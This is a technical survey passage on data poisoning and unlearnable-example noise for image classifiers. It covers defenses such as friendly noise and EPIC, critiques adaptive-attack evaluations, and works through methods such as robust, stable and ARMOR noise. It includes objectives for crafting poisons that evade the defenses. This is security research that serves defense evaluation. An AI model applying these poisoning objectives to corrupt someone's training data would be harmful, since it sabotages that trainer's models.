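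A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the poisoner may change a pixel by up to 16 steps, and a change of $d$ gives a matching loss of $\mathcal{B}(d) = 1 - d/16$. The loss falls steadily as $d$ grows, so a poisoner who starts at $d = 0$ and follows the gradient reaches $d = 16$, where the loss is 0. If the trainer rounds $d$ to the nearest multiple of 8, the loss becomes a step function with zero slope at $d = 0$, so the same poisoner never moves. But $d = 16$ still gives a loss of 0, and a poisoner who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient will reach it.

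Randomness can also make a useful gradient hard to estimate. If the average gradient for a pixel is 0.1 but individual draws vary with a standard deviation of 2, one draw has the correct sign only about 52% of the time. The average of 400 draws has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the correct sign about 84% of the time. The simulated attack uses random targets and changing labels, so the poisoner may have faced a similar problem.

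The 0% success rate comes from the simpler attack, in which only the surrogate used the defense, so gradient masking does not directly explain it. But the failed attempt does not show how well a poisoner could do by modeling the defense fully and optimizing successfully.

Feature plots by Geiping and colleagues provide some evidence that the defense changes the network in a useful way. Poisons designed to gather around the target no longer did so. The network also assigned poisoned images near the target to the target's true class despite their different training labels, so the poisons became something like mislabeled examples of that class. This could plausibly make the network robust, but the plots cover only the poisons that these attacks found.

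### Friendly noise and random noise

Liu and colleagues' defense needs much less computation. They argue that a faint perturbation must move a training image into a small region of unusually high training loss to give it the gradient the poisoner wants. A further small change should then move the image out of that region, so that it no longer has that gradient.

The trainer first trains the network for five epochs with random noise, then computes a separate "friendly" perturbation for each image:

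$$\epsilon_i = \arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \zeta} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \epsilon)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big) - \lambda \|\epsilon\|_2.$$

The first term measures how much the noise changes the network's class probabilities. The second rewards larger noise, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The result is the largest noise the program can find, within the bound $\zeta$, that barely changes the prediction. This noise tends to be strong in some areas of the picture and almost absent in others.

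The friendly noise stays fixed for the rest of training. The trainer also adds new random noise $\mu_i$ each time the network sees an image, so the input becomes $x_i + \epsilon_i + \mu_i$. In the main version, the random noise, which Liu and colleagues call Bernoulli noise, shifts every pixel value up or down by 16/255. The friendly noise is also limited to 16/255, so together they can change a value by up to twice the poisoner's usual bound.

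The table shows success rates for ordinary gradient matching on CIFAR-10 over 20 poisoned datasets, with 80 epochs of training.

| Noise added by the trainer | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.50% |
| Friendly only, up to 32/255 | 10% | 91.73% |
| Bernoulli only, 32/255 | 5% | 89.31% |
| Uniform only, up to 32/255 | 0% | 91.61% |
| Friendly and Bernoulli, 16/255 each | 0% | 91.52% |
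| Friendly and uniform, up to 16/255 each | 5% | 91.91% |

The combined defense took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for Geiping and colleagues' method on the same hardware. Adding the optimized friendly noise improved accuracy considerably when the random noise was Bernoulli. But uniform random noise alone did as well as the full defense on both measures, so this test doesn't show that the friendly noise is necessary.

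The defense was weaker when the trainer retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 35% of the time and Poison Frogs 30%, though neither attack was adapted to the defense. Accuracy fell from about 92% to 79%.

### The adaptive test of friendly noise

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker would need too much computation to prepare for the random noise. With Bernoulli noise, an image with $p$ pixels has $2^p$ possible noise patterns, and the trainer draws a new one every time.

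The number of patterns is not itself an obstacle, however, because expectation over transformation needs only a sample of them. If the random changes are independent, average to zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, the poisoner's average matching loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,\mathcal{B}(\Delta + \mu) \approx \mathcal{B}(\Delta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{B}}{\partial \Delta_k^2}.$$

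This formula depends on the curvature in its last term, not on the number of patterns. Noise weakens a poison more in a narrow valley of the matching loss than in a broad one. The poisoner therefore has to find a broad valley within the perturbation bound, and there may not be one. The approximation holds only for small noise, so it is a rough guide at 16/255.

To test their claim, Liu and colleagues adapted Sleeper Agent, a hidden-trigger backdoor attack. One version added random Bernoulli noise to the attack's augmentation step, and another also added fixed friendly noise from earlier runs. Each figure is an average over 24 poisoned datasets and 40 epochs of training.

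| Noise the poisoner prepared for | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.48% ± 7.58 | 21.52% ± 8.39 |
| Bernoulli | 80.25% ± 8.13 | 31.05% ± 9.45 |
| Bernoulli and friendly | 79.08% ± 8.30 | 30.50% ± 9.40 |

Liu and colleagues' test is too small to show whether preparing for the defense helps an attack. They conclude that the adaptive attacks failed, because the success rates with and without preparation lie within the stated errors of one another. But preparation raised the measured success rate by 9 or 10 points, almost half of its original value. The printed errors give a 95% interval for the effect of preparing for Bernoulli noise that runs from a 15-point decrease to a 34-point increase.

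The errors themselves are probably too large. They match the formula for 24 trials that each either succeed or fail, for example

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2152 \times 0.7848}{24}} = 8.39\%.$$

Each trained network has its own success rate, measured on 1,000 patched images. Unless nearly every network misclassified all or none of them, the true errors are smaller and the increase is harder to attribute to chance.

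The poisoner also used a fixed copy of the friendly noise from previous runs, but the trainer computes this noise from the poisoned images, so it changes whenever the poison does. A stronger attack would recompute the noise regularly and average several random draws at each step. The defense still kept most of its effect against the attacks Liu and colleagues tried, lowering the success rate by about 49 points.

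### EPIC and the cost of adapting

The same three researchers also developed EPIC, a defense that removes suspicious images instead of adding noise. They introduced it in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* but did not test it against an adaptive attack.

EPIC builds on the finding that an attack can succeed with only a few of its poisoned images. For gradient matching, the smallest sufficient set the researchers found contained about 8% of the 500 altered images. They also found that, early in training, the gradients of these effective poisons drift away from those of other images in their class and from one another.

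After a warm-up period, the program chooses a set of representative images, called medoids, for each class, so that every image in the class has a gradient close to that of some medoid. It then assigns each image to the medoid with the closest gradient. If a medoid has no other image assigned to it, the program drops it from the training set. The program repeats this process every few epochs.

EPIC reduced the success rate of ordinary gradient matching, at a perturbation bound of 16/255, from 90% to 10% with a mild setting and to 0% with a stronger one. Accuracy fell from 92.01% to 91.15% and 89.07%, respectively. The paper also proves a bound on the training loss after EPIC drops images, but this concerns how well the network learns and doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail.

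To get past EPIC, a poisoner would have to make effective poisons whose gradients stay close enough together that none looks isolated. The EPIC paper argues that keeping the gradients similar throughout training would take too much computation to be practical and might weaken the attack. It leaves a better choice of starting images to future work.

The cost argument is not very convincing without a test. If $g_i$ is the gradient of poisoned image $i$, a poisoner could add a penalty for gradients that are far apart:

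$$\min_{\Delta} \; \mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta) + \frac{\beta}{P^2}\sum_{i,j} \|g_i - g_j\|^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The poisoner would need to compute this at several stages of training, but MetaPoison already optimizes over 24 surrogates at different stages. Geiping and colleagues make a more general objection to filters, which is that a poisoner can use any measure of abnormality as something to minimize.

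*Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that may provide better starting images. The poisoner uses an image generator to create new pictures instead of altering randomly chosen ones, steering it toward natural-looking pictures of the right class and weakly toward a low gradient-matching loss. An ordinary attack then perturbs the pictures, and the poisoner keeps the most promising results.

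Their generator matches each picture's gradient to the adversarial gradient separately, not just the average. This could make the poisons less isolated. If every poison's gradient has a cosine of at least $c$ with the adversarial gradient, any two poisons' gradients have a cosine of at least $2c^2 - 1$ (0.62 when $c = 0.9$). But EPIC measures distances, which also depend on the size of the gradients, so similar directions might not be enough to get past it.

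### Telling robustness from a weak attack

A convincing test should first show that more optimization no longer helps the poisoner. Geiping and colleagues used one random starting point per poison in their adaptive test, compared with eight in the original gradient-matching experiments. They say that extra starting points help only slightly, but that may not hold for a defended network. Plotting success against the number of steps, starting points and random draws would show whether the attack had reached its limit. Each of their trials took about eight hours, mostly spent training the surrogate and final networks, which helps explain why they ran so few variations.

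Attack success also depends on how long the model trains. In the EPIC paper, gradient matching succeeded on 25% of 100 undefended datasets after 40 epochs and on 45% after 200. He et al. found that success declined slightly with longer training, so testers can't assume that either shorter or longer training is the harder case for a defense.

Another useful check is to give the poisoner much more power. If the attack still fails when it should be easy, the optimization is probably broken. Geiping and colleagues raised the share of poisoned images to 10%, enough to cover an entire CIFAR-10 class. The attack's success rose gradually with the amount of poison, as expected if the optimization works at least in part.

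As with CutMix, testers should also try poisons made on an undefended surrogate and report the higher success rate. In the friendly-noise test, the adapted attacks did at least as well as the unadapted one, so there is no sign that adapting weakened the attack.

Testing a defense against a different attack objective can reveal weaknesses that a longer run of the same attack would miss. The sharpness-aware method of He and colleagues is a natural candidate because it is designed to keep the poison effective when the network's weights change. At a bound of 8/255, it also raised the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack, from 31.5% to 49.3% on an undefended ResNet-18. It might not help against friendly noise, however, because it flattens the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, while friendly noise acts on the pixels.

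It is also possible to look for the weakness without making any poison. Xu and colleagues define a poisoning distance, which is the smallest single step in the weights that makes a trained network give the target image the poisoner's label:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : F(x^*, \theta - \eta g) = y^{\mathrm{adv}}\}, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^*, \theta), y^{\mathrm{adv}}\big).$$

Here $F(x^*, \cdot) = y^{\mathrm{adv}}$ means that the network's top answer is the poisoner's label. On undefended networks, targets with a shorter distance were generally easier to attack. If a defended network had similar distances but attacks on it failed, it would be reasonable to suspect gradient masking. The measure is imperfect, since for images of horses, the wrong label that was easiest to induce had a longer average distance than the hardest one.

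The test should also include enough easy targets, since a random sample of 20 may contain only a few.

### Later tests by other researchers

People who design a defense have less reason than outsiders to keep trying to break it. Geiping's team included several of the inventors of gradient matching, so it had the expertise to build a strong attack, but it was still testing its own defense.

The EPIC and friendly-noise papers independently retested that defense and found that it worked. On 100 public gradient-matching datasets with a bound of 8/255, its strongest setting reduced the attack's success rate from 25% to 0%. Liu and colleagues also measured 0% on 20 datasets at 16/255 with 80 epochs of training, where accuracy was 91.29%, about two points below the undefended network. Both retests used ordinary poisons, not ones designed to defeat the defense.

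Friendly noise and EPIC have become standard baselines. *Mendata* (2023), which proposes a way to purify manipulated training data, uses both and describes friendly noise with Bernoulli noise as the state of the art against clean-label poisoning. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two with its own defense, which rebuilds each image from a limited set of learned components. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10. Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor whose trigger is a faint pattern.

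| Defense | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 43.95% | 46% |
| EPIC | 10% | 27.31% | 42% |
| Friendly noise | 0% | 8.32% | 8% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 1.78% | 0% |

In Branch and colleagues' tests, EPIC provided almost no protection against Bullseye Polytope, although EPIC's own paper reports that the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 0% when the trainer retrained all layers of a pretrained network. The difference may come from the settings, which are hard to trace because Branch and colleagues cite unrelated papers for both EPIC and friendly noise. They also had a competing defense to promote.

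None of these attacks was designed to counter the defenses either. JPEG compression, a routine way to shrink image files, matched or beat friendly noise against all three, which shows that even a simple defense can score well against an attack that wasn't designed to counter it.

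## Unlearnable images that withstand adversarial training

In most of the experiments so far, the poisoner altered about 1% of the training images to cause one kind of mistake. An owner who wants to make a photo collection useless for training can alter every image in it.

Fu and colleagues designed noise for image owners who expect the trainer to combine crops and flips with adversarial training. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, noise optimized without crops and flips left test accuracy at 91.69%, close to the 92.37% for clean images. Noise optimized with them reduced accuracy to 25.41%. This protection requires the owner to change pixel values by more than the trainer does during adversarial training.

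### Noise that leaves little to learn

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, assume that owners can add noise to their own images before publishing them but can't correct it afterward or influence the training. Their method relies on a network learning little from an image it already classifies confidently and correctly. If the network gives the correct class a probability $q$, the usual loss is $-\log q$, and its gradient with respect to that class's score is $q - 1$. The gradient is −0.5 at $q = 0.5$ but only −0.01 at $q = 0.99$. Noise that pushes $q$ close to 1 therefore leaves the network almost no error to correct.

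To find this error-minimizing noise, the owner solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \rho_u} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the surrogate and $\rho_u$ is the owner's perturbation bound. The surrogate's weights and the noise both lower the same loss. The program trains the surrogate for a few steps, adjusts the noise, and repeats until the surrogate's error rate falls below a chosen threshold. Each adjustment moves every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, then clips the noise to the bound:

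$$\delta_i \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\rho_u,\, \rho_u]}\big(\delta_i - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_i} \ell)\big).$$

With a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this noise reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.77% to 19.93%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Using the same pattern for all images of a class reduced accuracy further, to 16.42%, but such a pattern is easier to discover. Huang and colleagues also tried four augmentation techniques, which raised accuracy to 58.51% at most. Adversarial training raised it to about 79%.

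### How adversarial training can cancel the noise

Adversarial training uses the highest-loss version of each image within the trainer's bound $\rho_a$. If $\delta_i^u$ is the owner's noise, the trainer solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i^a\|_\infty \le \rho_a} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i^u + \delta_i^a), y_i\big).$$

If the owner raises a pixel value from 100 to 108, a trainer with a bound of 8 can choose any value from 100 to 116, which includes the original. A trainer with a bound of 4 can lower it only to 104, so at least half of the change remains.

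The same reasoning applies to the whole image. If $\rho_a \ge \rho_u$, the trainer can choose $\delta^a = -\delta^u$, and therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta^a\|_\infty \le \rho_a} \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \delta^u + \delta^a), y\big) \;\ge\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x + \delta^u - \delta^u), y\big) \;=\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big).$$

No noise within the owner's bound can then push the trainer's loss below the loss on the clean image, so the owner can't make the image look already learned. The inequality also helps the trainer, because lowering the adversarial loss lowers an upper bound on the clean loss. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves this bound for any data distribution. The argument still holds under crops and flips. Both are linear, so subtracting $t(\delta^u)$ from $t(x + \delta^u)$ leaves $t(x)$, and moving the noise to other pixels doesn't make it larger.

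A simplified model from Tao and colleagues shows how the trainer's perturbation changes what a classifier learns. Each example has one strong feature, with an average of +1 or −1 depending on its class, and many weak features, with averages of +0.01 or −0.01. All have a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier is right about 92% of the time. A poisoner who shifts every weak feature by 0.02 can reverse its relation to the class, and the best classifier for the poisoned data is then no better than chance on clean data. Adversarial training that allows for shifts of 0.02 produces a classifier that ignores the weak features and is right about 84% of the time.

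A trainer can overcome ordinary error-minimizing noise by training adversarially at a bound much smaller than the owner's. Fu and colleagues tested noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training reached 13.20% accuracy. Adversarial training raised this to 22.08% at a training bound of 1/255, 71.43% at 2/255 and 88.62% at 4/255. A network trained on clean images at 4/255 reached 89.51%, so the noise had lost nearly all its effect at half the owner's bound. The owner had chosen the noise to minimize the loss on the published images, without accounting for the slightly altered versions used in adversarial training.

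### Preparing for the trainer's perturbation

Fu and colleagues' robust error-minimizing noise has to keep the loss low even after the trainer's worst perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i^u\|_\infty \le \rho_u} \; \max_{\|\delta_i^a\|_\infty \le \rho_a} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i^u + \delta_i^a), y_i\big).$$

Here $\rho_a$ is the owner's guess at the training bound, and the cancellation argument requires it to be smaller than $\rho_u$. This objective takes no account of augmentation. The full version adds expectation over transformation (EOT), an average over random transformations $t$:

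$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i^u\|_\infty \le \rho_u} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \; \max_{\|\delta_i^a\|_\infty \le \rho_a} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i + \delta_i^u) + \delta_i^a), y_i\big).$$

The maximum comes after the transformation because the trainer first crops or flips an image and then perturbs the result. Each transformed version therefore has its own worst perturbation. For CIFAR-10, the program repeats the following steps 5,000 times, with 128 images at a time:

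1. It gives each image some initial noise.
2. It draws five random combinations of crop and flip and applies them to the noisy images.
3. For each combination, it takes ten gradient steps that raise the surrogate's loss, which imitates the trainer's perturbation.
4. It holds these perturbations fixed, sends the gradients back through the crops and flips, and averages them. It then adjusts the noise to lower the loss and clips it to the owner's bound.
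5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, it draws one more transformation, finds the worst perturbation for it, and trains the surrogate on the resulting images.

The program then freezes the surrogate and optimizes the final noise for every image in the same way. Step 4 holds the perturbations fixed, which is an approximation because ten gradient steps may not find the worst perturbation.

The nested loops make the method slow. Adjusting the noise for one batch takes 10 × 5 × (10 + 1) = 550 gradient calculations, and training the surrogate takes another 11. Ordinary error-minimizing noise with ten adjustments per batch takes 11, about one fiftieth as many. The measured times for CIFAR-10 are close to this ratio, at 22.6 hours for robust noise and 0.4 hours for ordinary noise on one graphics processor. For 100 classes of ImageNet, the times were 51.2 and 3.9 hours on four processors, a ratio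 of about 13 to 1.

### The effect of averaging over crops and flips

Fu and colleagues made robust noise with and without expectation over transformation (EOT), limiting the data owner's perturbations to 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images, so lower figures mean better protection.

| Training bound | Clean images | Noise for 2/255, no EOT | Noise for 2/255, EOT | Noise for 4/255, no EOT | Noise for 4/255, EOT |
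|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 29.15% | 20.60% | 18.55% | 27.09% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 91.69% | 25.41% | 91.76% | 30.69% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 89.17% | 75.14% | 89.41% | 48.16% |

Without expectation over transformation (EOT), the noise gave almost no protection against adversarial training, even at the bound it was made for. With EOT, noise made for a bound of 2/255 lowered accuracy by 67 points at that bound.

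The trainer used crops and flips in every row, and noise made without EOT still worked in the row for ordinary training. Fu and colleagues write that standard augmentation easily defeats such noise, but their results show this only when the trainer also uses adversarial training. They give no figures for adversarial training without crops and flips, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure adversarial training would have caused alone. Shifting the pattern may leave it learnable but unable to withstand the trainer's perturbation. The surrogate may also matter, because the objective without EOT trains it on untransformed images.

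EOT sometimes made the noise less effective. Under ordinary training, noise made for 4/255 left accuracy at 27.09% with EOT and 18.55% without it. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 10.14% and 7.03%. For noise made for 2/255, however, EOT helped on both datasets. As in the four-pixel example, a pattern that must work under more conditions may become weaker under each of them. A bound of 8/255 may be too small for noise that must withstand crops, flips and a large perturbation together. Fu and colleagues don't report error margins for these figures, and a model with any of these accuracies would be of little use to the trainer.

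### Choosing a training bound to prepare for

Underestimating the bound used in adversarial training weakens a data owner's protection more than overestimating it. When the trainer used 4/255, noise made for 2/255 left accuracy at 75.14%, about 27 points higher than noise made for 4/255. When the trainer used 2/255, noise made for 4/255 left accuracy only about 5 points higher than the best choice.

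Fu and colleagues found that noise prepared for adversarial training at half the owner's bound gave consistent protection, but a trainer can use a larger bound. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) retested robust noise with an owner's bound of 8/255. Accuracy was 39.45% at a training bound of 4/255 but 81.91% at 6/255. At 8/255 it was 85.99%, slightly above the 85.10% for clean images.

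The owner can respond by making the noise stronger. Fu and colleagues doubled the owner's bound to 16/255 and designed the noise to withstand adversarial training at 8/255. Models trained at 8/255 then reached only 36.37% accuracy, compared with 84.79% for clean images. But stronger noise is easier to see, and the owner has to choose its strength before the trainer chooses a bound.

Even when adversarial training defeats the noise, it lowers accuracy and takes several times as much computation per step as ordinary training. In Zhu and colleagues' test, ordinary training on clean images reached 94.45% accuracy, and a trainer who defeated the noise at 8/255 ended up about 8 points lower. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which proposes a kind of noise that takes less computation to generate, counts the trainer's extra computation as a practical victory for the owner. That seems generous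 for its own noise, which lowered accuracy only from 80.59% to 79.25% at a training bound of 8/255.

The choice of baseline can make protection look stronger than it is. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training, 21.5 points below training on the original images. The implied baseline of 96% appears to come from ordinary training. If so, some of the gap is the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes, not an effect of the noise.

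### Partly protected collections and other networks

An owner often controls only some of the images a trainer collects. Fu and colleagues protected a random share of CIFAR-10 with noise made for 4/255 and compared training on all the images with training on only the clean ones.

| Share protected | Training at 2/255, all images | Training at 2/255, clean images only | Training at 4/255, all images | Training at 4/255, clean images only |
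|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.36% | 91.30% | 89.60% | 88.17% |
| 40% | 90.22% | 90.31% | 89.34% | 86.76% |
| 60% | 88.45% | 88.65% | 89.61% | 85.07% |
| 80% | 82.98% | 83.37% | 88.09% | 79.41% |
| 100% | 30.69% | – | 48.16% | – |

A small share of clean images was enough to train a fairly accurate model. At a training bound of 2/255, adding the protected images to the clean ones barely changed accuracy, so the noise still kept them from contributing much. At 4/255, adding them raised accuracy by almost 9 points when 80% of the collection was protected. The same training on fully protected data had given 48.16% accuracy, so the clean images apparently helped the network learn from the protected ones. The network may have learned features of the real pictures from the clean images and so depended less on the noise.

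Partial protection may be enough for someone who only wants to avoid recognition. Huang and colleagues added protective noise to the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset that contained 10,525 others. After ordinary training, the network correctly identified 16% of clean test photographs of the 50 people and 86% of those of everyone else. But it was still good at judging whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to extract useful facial features from the other faces and could apply them to the protected people.

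The protection also depends on which network the trainer uses. Fu and colleagues made their noise on a ResNet-18 and tested it on other designs at a training bound of 4/255. Accuracy was 40.65% for ResNet-50 and 65.23% for VGG-16. DenseNet-121, which connects each layer to many later ones, reached 81.48%, close to its 83.27% on clean images. Fu and colleagues suspect this is related to DenseNet's generally weaker results under adversarial training. Robust noise still works against DenseNet-121 under ordinary training, where Zhu and colleagues measured 21.87% accuracy. A trainer willing to use adversarial training could therefore avoid most of the protection by choosing DenseNet-121.

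### Random perturbations instead of worst-case ones

Fu and colleagues' program uses worst-case perturbations both to optimize the noise and to train the surrogate. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested the two uses separately in *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023). The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an owner's bound of 8/255 and a training bound of 4/255.

| Perturbation while optimizing the noise | Perturbation while training the surrogate | Accuracy | Time to make the noise |
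|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Worst-case | 46.72% | 22 hours |
| Worst-case | None | 88.28% | 15 hours |
| None | Worst-case | 37.90% | 6 hours |
| Random | Worst-case | 30.26% | 6 hours |

Adversarial training of the surrogate accounted for nearly all the protection. Optimizing the noise against worst-case perturbations made it less effective. Geiping and colleagues likewise saw no improvement from adding more of the trainer's procedure to the optimization when they tried running their own defense inside an attack.

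Liu and colleagues call their version stable error-minimizing noise. It keeps the adversarially trained surrogate but adds uniform random noise to each transformed image while optimizing the owner's noise. This is another use of EOT, with random pixel changes added to the crops and flips. It also takes less compute, because a random draw replaces ten gradient steps.

In the main comparison at a training bound of 4/255, the new method lowered accuracy from 48.16% to 31.92% and cut the time needed from 22.6 hours to 5.78 hours. At 2/255, it lowered accuracy from 25.41% to 11.49%, close to random guessing. Accuracy fell less on the 100-class ImageNet subset, from 41.66% to 37.82% at 4/255.

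To explain the gain, Liu and colleagues suggest that worst-case perturbations are fairly similar, so noise optimized against them overfits. They also saved the surrogate and the noise at several points during training and measured how well each resisted perturbation. Protection rose with the surrogate's robustness (a correlation of 0.96) and fell with the noise's robustness (−0.59). These correlations are weak evidence of a cause, because many things change together during training. The comparison in the table is stronger evidence.

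The improvement wasn't uniform. DenseNet-121 still reached 77.85%, and on CIFAR-100 the new noise barely lowered VGG-16's accuracy, from 57.14% with clean images to 57.11%, whereas robust noise had lowered it to 48.85%. Against a training bound of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, noise made for 3/255 unexpectedly left accuracy higher, at 62.09%, than noise made for 2/255, at 35.63%. The reported errors of about 1 and 3 points are too small to explain this difference.

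It is also unclear whether stable noise helps when the owner protects only part of the data. With 80% of CIFAR-10 protected and a training bound of 2/255, Liu and colleagues list 82.98% for their noise and 84.82% for robust noise. But Fu and colleagues had already published 82.98% for robust noise in that setting. One of the figures may be a copying error, but the trainer gets a usable model either way.

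*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested both methods under adversarial training. On ResNet-18, accuracy was 59.12% with robust noise and 32.43% with stable noise, which supports the original comparison. On VGG19, accuracy was 63.54% and 65.03% respectively, so stable noise lost its advantage when the trainer used a different architecture from the surrogate's.

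### Noise that still works at equal bounds

Liu and colleagues conclude from the cancellation argument that protection becomes infeasible once the training bound reaches the owner's bound, but the inequality is too weak to establish this. It keeps the clean loss below the adversarial loss, which helps the trainer little if the adversarial loss stays high. An owner can therefore try to make the images harder to learn instead of making them look already learned.

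Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, made unlearnable images that withstand adversarial training by giving images from different classes similar features. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) explains that one version of the method pushes each image's features away from the center of its class, and another pulls them toward the nearest other class. On CIFAR-10, with the noise and the adversarial training both bounded at 8/255, accuracy fell by 13.31 points, about as much as if the trainer had lost 83% of the data. But the noise offers little protection against ordinary training, which reached 91.96% accuracy on the protected images in Zhu and colleagues' retest.

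Zhu and colleagues' own noise works against both ordinary and adversarial training. It makes the features of images within a class very similar, so the network learns less about how real images in that class vary. Accuracy was 9.95% with ordinary training and 70.56% with adversarial training at 8/255, compared with 85.10% for clean images. This is the largest reduction at equal bounds in their comparison, although a model with 70% accuracy may still be useful for some purposes.

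Wang and colleagues combined pixel noise of up to 8/255 with color shifts, which they limit by measures of visual similarity instead of the usual pixel bound. The shifts change the brightness of the red, green and blue channels by separate amounts for each class. Under adversarial training, a ResNet-18 reached 78.91% accuracy with a basic version of the pixel noise alone and 42.47% with the color shifts alone. The complete method, which uses both and several surrogates, reduced accuracy to 24.41%. These results are consistent with the cancellation argument, because a trainer can't fully undo a color shift that is larger than the training bound.

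## Unlearnable images optimized against strong augmentation

Crops and flips are mild compared with the augmentation that some trainers use. In *ARMOR*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a wide ResNet, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise. When they added DeepAA, an augmentation policy learned from data, test accuracy rose from 21.38% to 66.14%. With Fu and colleagues' robust noise, which is designed to withstand crops, flips and adversarial training, it rose from 24.50% to 50.38%. The team then made their own noise, also called ARMOR, by optimizing it through DeepAA's operations. This noise held accuracy under DeepAA to 30.73%.

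### What a learned policy adds

DeepAA stacks several layers of augmentation. Each layer draws an operation at random from a list, and DeepAA learns the probability of each operation. In Gong and colleagues' tests, the list has 17 operations plus the option of leaving the image unchanged. Eight operations move or cover pixels, including rotation, shearing, cropping and cutout. The other nine change pixel values, such as by inverting them, adjusting the contrast or weakening the color.

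Like gradient matching, the program compares gradients by cosine similarity. For each layer, it searches for the probabilities that best align the average training gradient of the augmented images with that of the originals. The policy can then vary the images heavily without changing what the network should learn from them.

Other augmentations recovered less accuracy. With a ResNet-18, DeepAA raised accuracy on error-minimizing noise from 25.08% to 56.05%, but mixup raised it only to 33.65%. Both results are far below the 94.49% that the same network reached on unprotected images.

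The starting figures in these comparisons are labeled "no augmentation" but probably include crops and flips. Gong and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 94.09% on clean images with this label. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, a ResNet-18 reached 83.93% without any augmentation and 91.45% with crops and flips. The *ARMOR* experiments therefore seem to measure the effect of adding a stronger augmentation policy to the standard crops and flips.

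Huang and colleagues tested this kind of protection against augmentation in 2021, and Fu and colleagues reported in 2022 that the noise could fail under it. Gong and colleagues' claim in *ARMOR* to be the first to reveal this threat is therefore hard to accept. *ARMOR* also omits the average over crops and flips when it states Fu and colleagues' objective. Its new contribution is a broad test of learned augmentation policies, along with noise designed to withstand them.

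### How ARMOR makes its noise

ARMOR keeps the objective for error-minimizing noise but computes the loss on augmented images. The image owner has to guess the trainer's network and augmentation policy. Gong and colleagues changed the surrogate, the choice of augmentation and the method for updating the noise.

Their surrogate is a ResNet-18 with an added module that relates distant parts of the image. An ordinary convolution combines only neighboring positions. The module computes a new feature $b_i$ at position $i$ from the features $a_j$ at every position:

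$$b_i = \frac{1}{C(a)} \sum_{j} e^{\varphi(a_i)^{\top}\phi(a_j)} \, W a_j.$$

Here $\varphi$, $\phi$ and $W$ are learned linear maps, and $C(a)$ keeps the result at a reasonable scale. The exponential gives more weight to positions whose features match those at $i$. Gong and colleagues reason that augmentation makes networks rely less on small local details, so a surrogate that uses information from the whole image should better approximate a network trained with augmentation.

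To choose an augmentation, the program takes two batches of protected images from the same class, $B_1$ and $B_2$. It tries each operation $o$ on the second batch and keeps the one whose gradient best matches that of the first:

$$p_k = \arg\max_{o} \; \cos\big(\nabla B_1,\; \nabla\, o(B_2)\big) \quad \text{for class } k.$$

It repeats this choice as the noise changes. The rule copies DeepAA's criterion, which makes sense if the trainer uses DeepAA. But it favors operations that disturb the gradient least, and the list includes leaving the image unchanged. An owner who wanted to guard against the worst case would look for the operation that disturbs the gradient most.

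The last change concerns the size of the steps that update the noise. Ordinary error-minimizing noise uses a fixed step. ARMOR keeps a running average $n_{i,t}$ of the squared gradient size for each image $i$ and uses the step

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{\sum_i n_{i,t}}},$$

where $\gamma$ and $c$ are constants. The steps become shorter when the gradients are large.

### Accuracy under each augmentation

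The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images, where lower accuracy means better protection. All three kinds of noise have a bound of 8/255.

| Trainer adds | Unprotected | Error-minimizing noise | Robust noise | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.09% | 25.08% | 24.15% | 12.85% |
| Feature distillation | 92.91% | 31.17% | 32.67% | 16.13% |
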